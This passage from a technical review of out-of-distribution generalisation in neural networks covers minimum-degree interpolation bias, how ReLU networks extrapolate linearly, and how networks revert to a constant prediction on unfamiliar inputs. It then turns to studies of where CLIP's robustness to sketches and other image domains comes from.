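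A more basic limit on what these studies show about OOD generalisation is their choice of test. Chiang and colleagues, Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues tested their networks on more images from the same collections as the training images. Alexander and colleagues came closer to an OOD test by measuring error only on combinations of matrix entries about which the training data contained no direct information. Yoshida's theorem also applies beyond the training distribution, since a student network that reproduces the teacher exactly is right on every input, but it assumes that the student can reproduce the teacher.

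Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalises depends on the test distribution as well as the training set. The volume hypothesis can therefore be true for one test and false for another. Suppose 90% of the weight settings that fit the red squares and blue circles sort them by colour, and the other 10% sort them by shape. Guess and check would then score 100% on new red squares and blue circles, but would average 10% on blue squares if the correct labels follow shape.

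## What networks predict where they have no data

Researchers can prove what some kinds of network will predict in a region where they had no training examples. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) isolate this question by training a network on every possible input in one part of the input space and testing it only on the rest. More examples from the seen part would add nothing, so success on the unseen part depends on the network's inductive bias.

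### The lowest-degree fit

Abbe and colleagues study functions of d inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of different inputs, each product with its own coefficient. No input needs to appear twice in a product, because its square is always 1. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). A function's degree is the number of inputs in its longest product, so this majority vote has degree 3.

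The min-degree interpolator is the unique function that fits all the training data with as little weight as possible on long products of input variables. The comparison between two fits starts with the sum of squared coefficients on the longest products, and moves to shorter products only if these sums are equal.

Suppose there are three variables, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is x₁x₂, whatever x₃ is. If the training data include only the four cases with x₁ = +1, the lower-degree function x₂ fits them perfectly. But it is wrong on all four unseen cases, where the correct answer is −x₂.

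If the data also includes the two inputs with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, where the correct answer is −1, then x₂ no longer fits and the lowest-degree fit becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the two remaining inputs, x₁ and x₂ are both −1, so this fit gives −3, but the correct answer is +1.

Finally, we add one of those two inputs, say (−1, −1, +1), to the training data. Any other function that fits the data now differs from x₁x₂ only on the eighth input, (−1, −1, −1), so the difference is a multiple of (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃), which is zero on the other seven. Expanding the product gives an x₁x₂x₃ term, so every other fit has degree 3. The lowest-degree fit is x₁x₂, which is right on the eighth input.

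| Training inputs | Lowest-degree fit | Result on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 with x₁ = +1 | x₂ | wrong on all 4 |
| Also the 2 with x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | wrong on both |
| Also (−1, −1, +1) | x₁x₂ | right on the last one |

The learner has the same bias in all three rows, and whether that bias helps depends on which inputs the training data include. The top row shows a general failure. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the min-degree interpolator does not depend on any input variable that never varied in training, so it cannot be the right function if the answer depends on that variable.

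### Which networks learn it

Abbe and colleagues' main theorem covers random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training only adjusts how much each hidden unit contributes to the output. The correct answer must depend on a fixed number of the d inputs, and those same inputs must define the unseen region. The activation function must meet a technical condition that rules out ReLU. Under these assumptions, as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, gradient descent from zero converges to a function that differs from the min-degree interpolator by an error that vanishes as d grows.

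The reason is that random hidden units contain very little of any long product. On average, the squared coefficient of a product of k inputs in one unit is about d⁻ᵏ, so building that product with coefficient c takes weights with a squared norm of about c²dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit, which is therefore the one with the smallest value of

Σ c² dᵏ,

summed over all its products. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, x₁x₂ costs 10,000 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 costs only 201. With three inputs the costs are 9 and 7, and a nearly even mixture of the two functions would be cheaper than either. The theorem therefore applies to the example above only if the network also has many irrelevant inputs.

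They also proved a limited version for networks without non-linear activations, in which one input is always +1 during training. If the starting weights are small enough, the trained network gives that input almost no weight and learns a constant instead. The proof covers networks whose layers only rescale the inputs, and two-layer fully connected networks with suitable starting weights.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on every 15-input string in the seen region and repeated each experiment ten times. When the target was x₁x₂ and the training data left out every string with both inputs at −1, the transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. In another experiment, the target was x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ and the training data included only strings where x₁x₂x₃ = +1. In those strings, the product of any two of these three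 inputs equals the third, and the transformer learned approximately x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂.

Other networks follow the rule less closely. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers kept some weight on the longer products, and large learning rates could increase that weight. The researchers also tested a transformer in which each position receives information only from earlier ones, without separate position information. When the target was x₁x₂, the product of the first two inputs, and x₁ was always +1 in training, the transformer learned 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂, a roughly even mix of the lowest-degree fit and the target. For most other positions of the two inputs, it learned nearly the lowest-degree fit. The rule can also fail when every input affects the answer, as Zhou and colleagues found in an experiment on logical AND.

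The lowest-degree bias may explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those they trained on. Suppose a network must multiply k inputs, each +1 or −1, but trains only on strings with at most r values of −1. Since multiplying by +1 changes nothing, r acts as the length of the problem. Exactly one function of degree r or less fits the training strings, and Abbe and colleagues prove that its test loss is larger than (k − 1 choose r)². With ten inputs and r = 5, this bound is 126², or 15,876, even though every correct answer is +1 or −1.

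A different bias can correct such an error without new data. In one experiment, the inputs were arranged in a circle and the target was the sum of the products of every three neighbours. The training data left out strings whose first three values were −1. Rotating the inputs does not change this target but changes the lowest-degree fit. When the researchers penalised the transformer for changing its output after they rearranged the inputs, its error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. This method relied on knowing beforehand that the target was symmetrical.

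The rule that models learn the lowest-degree fit to their training data does not extend easily to inputs with more than two possible values. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) give a counterexample in which the correct answer is always 1, x₁ is always 1 in training, and the other inputs take at least three values each. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but a random features model with the activation (1 + z)² converges to ⅖x₁ + ⅗, which is 0.2 when x₁ is −1. They prove that the rule holds if the random first-layer weights are very small, or if the inputs are coded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. In their experiments, transformers with integer inputs sometimes learned the lowest-degree fit and sometimes a higher-degree one.

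### Straight lines beyond the data

When inputs are real numbers, a network may have to predict far beyond the range of its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out what ReLU networks do there in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b). If x moves away from the origin along x = tv, for a fixed direction v, the unit's output is max(0, t(w·v) + b). This has at most one kink, after which it is either zero or a straight line. A two-layer network adds up these units, so its output is also a straight line once t has passed every kink.

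That argument does not show how far away the last kink is, which is what Xu and colleagues' theorem adds. For a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error, every direction v has a slope β such that, for any h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞,

and the difference is below ε once t is of order 1/ε. The proof assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. In experiments on ordinary networks of various widths and depths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as they left the training range.

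A ReLU network therefore cannot keep following a curve far beyond its training data. If it matched the value and slope of x² exactly at x = 3, where its data ended, and continued in a straight line, it would predict 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, the networks did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

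A ReLU network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target function is linear. Suppose the target is 2x and all the training inputs are positive. The function 2x fits the data, but so does max(0, 2x), which gives 0 for every negative input. A ReLU network can represent both functions, whereas linear regression can only fit 2x.

Xu and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition that removes this ambiguity. It assumes that the target is linear and that the training distribution covers a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. In the same idealised regime, a two-layer ReLU network then converges to the correct function everywhere as the number of examples grows. Xu and colleagues also show that 2d well-chosen examples are enough in d dimensions, one in each of d perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction. With one input, two examples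 would be enough if there were one on each side of zero, but a million positive examples would not meet the condition.

Their experiments agreed with the theorem. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when one input was constant or some inputs had only one sign. The researchers suggest that shortcuts can arise in the same way. If every camel in the training photographs is in a desert, the data doesn't cover the directions that combine a camel with another background.

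Two later papers extend the idea of coverage. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a ReLU network can correctly continue a piecewise linear function beyond the training region if all the function's kinks lie inside that region. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth could represent the whole pattern, but it does not produce the other 47 teeth because it has no data on where they turn. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) predicts that a network will fail whenever test inputs vary in feature directions that the training examples do not cover. In its experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

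The activation function affects which targets a network can extrapolate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated a quadratic target, but four-layer networks did not, because the extra layers introduce higher powers.

### Matching the architecture to the task

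Graph neural networks seem to be an exception to these limits, because they can solve some non-linear problems on graphs much larger than any they trained on. A graph network stores a list of numbers for each node. It updates the list by applying a small network, here a ReLU network, to the node and each of its neighbours and combining the results, usually by adding them.

Xu and colleagues explain the exception with the shortest-path problem. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeatedly computing

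distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u).

If a node has neighbours at distances 3 and 5 from the starting point, with edges of length 4 and 1, its shortest distance is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1. A graph network that combines its neighbours by taking a minimum can copy this algorithm if its ReLU part learns only to add. Addition is linear, so it can carry over to larger numbers. If the graph network sums over its neighbours instead, the ReLU part has to learn a non-linear function, which it is unlikely to get right outside the training range. In the experiments, the networks with a built-in minimum did much better on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths. The choice between a minimum and a sum mattered less on graphs like those in the training set.

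Even with the right architecture, a network needs varied training data to extrapolate. For the task of finding the largest number of connections that any node has, Xu and colleagues prove that graph networks that combine node information only by adding do not extrapolate well. In the idealised regime and with identical node features, a one-layer network that takes a maximum at the end learns the correct function if the training graphs are varied enough. The condition uses four numbers from each graph: the largest and smallest number of connections, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. Across the training set, these lists of four numbers must span four dimensions. A cycle of N nodes gives (2, 2, 2N, 2N), so a training set made up only of cycles cannot meet the condition, however many it contains. In experiments, networks trained on cycles had higher errors than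 networks trained on trees or general graphs.

Designers can also build the non-linear part of a task into the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how objects move under gravity. For each pair of objects, they gave it the displacement multiplied by a mass and divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, since the network could already compute it from the positions and masses, but it left only linear steps to learn, and predictions for unseen masses and distances improved.

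Aguilar and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They trained two otherwise identical networks to predict sin x between −π and π, giving one x as input and the other sin x and cos x. Both had errors of 0.3% within the training range. Between π and 3π, the network that received x had an error of 155.9%, while the other's error was still 0.3%. The second network had an easy task, since one of its inputs was the function it had to predict.

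Their test on planets is more informative. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its orbit's size and its star's mass. They trained models on 1,881 planets less than half the Earth-Sun distance from their stars, then predicted the periods of 481 planets farther out. Replacing the raw measurements with their logarithms reduced a neural network's error only from 79.0% to 60.9%. Linear regression on the logarithms, which extends the linear relationship beyond the training data, had an error of 3.8%.

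In-distribution tests may not reveal which assumption is right. The degree-9 polynomial approximation to the sine differs from it by less than 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π it reaches about 796, where the sine is 0. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for noisy data. Suppose two candidate functions differ by a root-mean-square amount ε over the training distribution, and a researcher has n examples with noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever test the researcher uses, for at least one of the two candidates the chance of identifying it correctly is at most

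Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 examples, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

A little data from outside the training range helped Aguilar and colleagues choose input features for the sine task more reliably than cross-validation did. They compared four sets of features by measuring errors on a strip just beyond the range, and this picked the sine and cosine features in all 300 trials. Cross-validation, which measures errors on held-out examples from inside the range, picked them in 81.3%. Even with the correct features, the networks needed enough examples to cover the input space. On a task with d periodic inputs, they needed roughly 4ᵈ examples, or about 4,000 for six inputs. Using the correct features for only some inputs could be worse than using them for none. With four inputs, it raised the error from 0.353 to between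 0.503 and 0.599.

### Reversion to a constant

A prediction that follows a straight line becomes more extreme with distance. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite in networks for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended towards a constant. That constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which is the value c that minimises the average training loss

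(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where yᵢ are the N training labels. For squared error, c is the average label. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class, so with ten equally common classes each gets a probability of 10%.

The pattern held across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could do so, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The result for Amazon reviews is weaker evidence than the other seven, because Kang and colleagues tested the network only on new reviews that it had misclassified, and a network is probably less confident on those anyway.

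Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the signal inside the network. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, mostly those that the training examples occupy. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The remaining signal comes mainly from the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, and their combined output was close to the optimal constant. Kang and colleagues also proved that in sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks, features must lie close to a single direction in each layer to produce a large output. They only hypothesised that the features of unfamiliar inputs usually do not lie close to this direction, though their measurements support it.

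This is compatible with linear extrapolation because the inputs change in a different way. Take a ReLU network whose only bias term is a constant b added at the end. Its output along a direction v is

f(tv) = b + t g(v),

where g(v) is the output of the rest of the network at v. Xu and colleagues keep v fixed and increase t, which gives a straight line. Rotating an image or redrawing it as a sketch changes v, while the pixel values stay within roughly the same range. If g is small in the new direction, the prediction is close to b. For example, with b = 0.5, suppose g is 4 in a familiar direction and 0.1 in an unfamiliar one. At t = 1 the predictions are 4.5 and 0.6. At t = 100 the unfamiliar input would get 10.5, far from the constant, but ordinary images do not become a hundred times brighter.

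Reverting to a constant can make errors less serious, although it is not successful generalisation, because the constant ignores the input. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10 images: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the constant is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often. A standard classifier never abstained, because its training labels always named a class. The labels and the loss determine the constant, while the tendency to revert to it comes from the network and its training.

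Images altered deliberately to fool a digit classifier were an exception, moving its predictions further from the constant. In networks that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces produced the usual reversion, but scattering extreme pixel values over them raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

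## Where CLIP's robustness to new kinds of image comes from

Abbe and colleagues knew exactly which inputs their networks had not been trained on, because they had deliberately left those inputs out. Researchers rarely know this about models trained on images from the web, such as CLIP. CLIP's accuracy on sketches and unusual viewpoints surprised researchers, and much of the dispute about the cause concerns what its training data already contained.

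Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. The training loss, called a contrastive loss, falls when an image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

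Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had built several harder tests from the same classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other artwork. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against random backgrounds. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, but most ImageNet models still lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it. Researchers call these changes natural distribution shifts, as opposed to synthetic ones like added noise or blur.

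ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, makes five times as many mistakes on seven tests with new kinds of image as it does on ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that most techniques for making networks more robust didn't help on such tests. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, though not all of those did better. CLIP later reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these tests by up to 75%, without training on ImageNet's labels.

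### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on sketches too. To allow for this, Taori's group proposed effective robustness, which for a model f is

ρ(f) = (accuracy of f on shifted images) − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet),

where β is a baseline fitted to many ordinary ImageNet models. The fit works best on a log-odds scale. With logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the baseline is the straight line

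logit β(x) = w logit(x) + b.

Suppose that w = 1 and b = −ln 9, so that the baseline divides a model's odds of being right by nine. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet has odds of 3 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 1 to 3 on sketches, or 25%. If the model scores 60% on sketches, its effective robustness is 35 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on ImageNet has odds of 9 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 1 to 1 on sketches, or 50%. If that model scores 50% on sketches, its effective robustness is zero, because it does no better than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

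CLIP's effective robustness was large, but most of it disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted the model to ImageNet. They kept CLIP's image features and fitted a linear classifier to them on ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. They could not say confidently whether the gain came from patterns that hold only on ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust, though in its comparison they kept a significant advantage.

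### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Radford's group had already found that the architecture and size of the network did not affect its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five other possible causes: the number of training images, the distribution they came from, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss.

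Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images as the explanation. When researchers trained models on random subsets of a training set, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted tests, but the models stayed on the same baseline relating the two accuracies. More images from the same distribution therefore improve accuracy without improving effective robustness.

To test whether the use of language in training explains CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them to make a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same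 images and their labels. Both followed about the same baseline, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised the new CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

These models were weak. The best one trained on captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on sketches, so a modest benefit from language might not have been visible on sketches.

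The second experiment instead removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million Flickr images with English text. CLIP does become robust when trained on this dataset. Fang's group took a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using a simple text search to assign the labels.

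| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. CLIP's text network was therefore not necessary.

The remaining possible explanations were the captions used at test time and the contrastive loss. Fang's group tried over a hundred combinations of caption wording, including random words around the class name. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as did mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. To test the loss, the group evaluated several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet, which showed little or no effective robustness.

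Fang's group concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution, particularly its diversity. The experiments support the claim about the training distribution better than the claim about diversity, because the group did not vary diversity by itself. ImageNet and YFCC also differ in how people chose the images and which subjects the images show.

### An objection to the measure

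Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that the effective robustness measure favours models that were not trained on ImageNet. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally looked more robust, but the ImageNet models did when they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

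The earlier example shows how this happens. A model trained on ImageNet that scores 75% there and 25% on sketches has an effective robustness of zero. A second model, trained on other data, also scores 25% on sketches but only 50% on ImageNet, because its training data is less like ImageNet's photographs. For that ImageNet score, the baseline predicts odds of 1 to 9 on sketches, or 10%. The second model therefore has an effective robustness of 15 points, although it is no better at sketches than the first.

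Shi and colleagues propose predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on two in-distribution tests, one for each training set. The baseline is then a plane instead of a line on a log-odds scale. They tested this on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. When the baseline used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection of similar images. With both tests, the average fell to 0.56. They report that the advantage of CLIP-like models also shrinks with the two-test baseline.

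This weakens the claim that CLIP has a special ability, but it does not support explanations based on language or the loss, since the correction accounts for what each model trained on. The correction may also be flawed, because it assumes that the training distributions resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted tests. If a web collection contains many sketches, a test set drawn from it will contain some too, and the correction may then remove part of the ability it is meant to measure.

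### Near-copies and whole domains

Early results suggested that CLIP does well mainly on kinds of image that are common on the web. Radford's group reported that CLIP scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, worse than a linear classifier that uses the raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like those digits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP was more robust than standard models to natural shifts, but generally not to the other kinds of shift in its benchmark.

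CLIP's robustness could have come from seeing the test images during training. Radford's group searched the training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. In the median dataset, 2.2% of the test images had a copy, and these copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't rule out an effect from training images that were very similar to test images but weren't copies.

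Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained CLIP again after removing web images that closely resembled the test images. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, deleted duplicates to leave about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch, so the remaining web data was no closer to the test than ImageNet was. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings from an existing CLIP model.

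This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score roughly 14% on the sketches. Near-copies therefore accounted for about 5 points of a roughly 36-point advantage. Removing images similar to any of six test sets gave much the same result, with 44.12% accuracy on the sketches.

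The study ruled out near-copies of test images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but the model still trained on sketches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs from the training data and left sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, and doubted that anyone could define a domain clearly enough to remove it completely.

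*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted web images into natural images and renditions. Natural images keep the fine texture of real objects, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified texture. An annotator labelled 19,000 images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and the researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest of the web images. They accepted an image only when the classifier's confidence passed a threshold at which it was right 98% of the time on held-out images. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

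At least 7.9% of the deduplicated web collection consisted of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 study's version, which excluded near-copies, still contained at least 11 million renditions, so the domain contamination remained. The researchers also removed natural images from the rendition tests, because these made up about a tenth of the images they checked in one collection of paintings.

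They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and measured its average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

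Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The total number of images stayed the same, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Using more natural images did not close the gap either. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images scored about 40% as high on most rendition tests as models trained on random web samples of the same size.

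Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is largely right for sketches and paintings, but their own results qualify it. The 17.81% accuracy is far better than chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models that had seen more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, which suggests that something they had learned from photographs carried over.

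Second, renditions do not explain CLIP's success with unusual photographs, such as those taken from odd viewpoints. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs selected because an ImageNet model misclassified them), CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the full range of web images. The web presumably contains many photographs taken from odd viewpoints, but this experiment did not remove them.

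### Mixing domains under control

Replacing photographs with renditions trains a model on the same domain it is tested on, so it does not show whether training on some new styles would help with a different one. To find out, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025) built training sets in which they controlled both the domains and the classes.

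They started with ImageNet-Captions and added images from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six domains: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and doodles. They chose 15 test classes, including bananas, lions and pizzas. For each test domain, such as sketches, they trained CLIP on four kinds of training set:

- photographs only
- photographs and the other domains, with no sketches
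- photographs and sketches, but no sketches of the 15 test classes
- photographs, the other domains and sketches, again with no sketches of the test classes.

All four training sets included photographs of every class. The test always used sketches of the 15 classes, with all 345 classes as possible answers. The second training set tests domain generalisation, because it contains no sketches. The last two test compositional generalisation, which is success on new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers also study this in language and other tasks. Here, the model is trained on photographs of lions and sketches of other subjects, but no sketches of lions.

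Kempf's group used the same network and kept the training sets at similar sizes, so extra domains did not mean extra data. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Training set | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Plus other domains | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Plus other classes of the test domain | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
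| Plus both | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |

Training on other domains raised accuracy on sketches by more than half, although the training data contained no sketches. It also helped with clip art, but made little difference to infographics and none to paintings. Of the domains added one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles improved it little or slightly lowered it. The number of domains is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on its own. A new domain helps when it has enough in common with the test domain.

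More surprisingly, the third row shows that seeing sketches of 330 other classes did not help the model recognise sketches of the 15 test classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every training sketch belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the rule "a sketch is never a lion" fitted the training data as well as the intended rule did.

They tested this by replacing the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. A model might still learn to associate sketches with those classes, but it could no longer choose those classes as wrong answers. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other domains, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The first scores were therefore low partly because the model was biased towards classes it had seen as sketches, and they understated how well it could recognise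 sketches of other classes.

This may also explain why deleting near-copies in 2023 lowered CLIP's performance so little. The remaining web data had photographs of dogs and sketches of many other things, and CLIP could have combined what it learned from each. Kempf's group propose this explanation but note that other factors could have contributed.

### Shared features inside the network

The model failed most clearly on doodles. In the most diverse setting, it classified doodles of familiar classes with 50.7% accuracy and doodles of the 15 test classes with 1.7%. It had learned to recognise doodles, but could not connect them with what it had learned about the test classes from other domains.

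One possible reason was that the captions encouraged the model to embed doodles separately from other images. Half of the captions for DomainNet images named the domain, as in "a doodle of a cat". When Kempf's group retrained the model with neutral captions such as "an image of a cat", the final embeddings of doodles were much closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the test classes was still only 0.7%.

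They next examined the layers before the final embedding. For each class and domain, they identified the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and the connections between them, then compared these circuits across domains. Doodles shared fewer important neurons with other domains, and their circuits were less similar to those of other domains, scoring 0.218 on a similarity measure that averaged 0.268 for the rest. If a network recognises doodles through a largely separate circuit, that circuit cannot help it recognise a doodled lion, because the network learned about lions in other circuits.

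The successful cases fit this account. Models trained on more domains shared more features between domains in their final embeddings, by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 4 for sketches. But these are only correlations, because Kempf's group did not force a network to share circuits and then check whether it generalised better.

Removing information about the domain from a network does not seem to make it more robust. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) studies domain contamination and compares ways of fine-tuning CLIP. A standard method that removes domain information from the whole image network did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A method that trained the network to represent the domain without using it to choose a class did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the most unfamiliar data.

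The network's architecture also affected how much CLIP gained from extra domains. Kempf's group repeated the experiment with two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-S-32, instead of the convolutional network ResNet-50.

| Image network | Sketches, photographs only | Sketches, plus other domains | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.6% | 31.8% | 12.2 points |
| Swin-T | 11.3% | 15.2% | 3.9 points |
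| ViT-S-32 | 5.9% | 8.2% | 2.3 points |

They correctly present this as confirmation that diversity helps with every architecture, but the gain was several times larger for one network than for the others on the same images. The transformers started from lower scores, so the comparison does not isolate their inductive bias. Still, the uneven gain means that "data determines robustness" is too simple for training sets of this size.

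Language may also matter more than Fang's group found. When Kempf's group trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, the classifiers' robustness also rose with the number of domains, but CLIP's was consistently higher. Kempf's group suggests that CLIP benefits from the richer information in captions. The captioned images in Fang's experiment were nearly all photographs. Captions might help more when the training images vary in style, but neither study tested that.

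### Covering a domain or preparing for a new one

Diverse data can improve performance on sketches because it includes sketches, or because other images teach the model something that also applies to sketches. Only the second is strictly OOD generalisation. Kempf's group also trained a model on all the data, including images of the 15 test classes in the test domain, which allows a comparison of the two effects.

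| Test domain | Gain from adding other domains | Further gain from adding the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 10.6 points | 14.2 points |
| Clip art | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Infographics | 1.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Paintings | −0.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Doodles | 4.0 points | 46.7 points |

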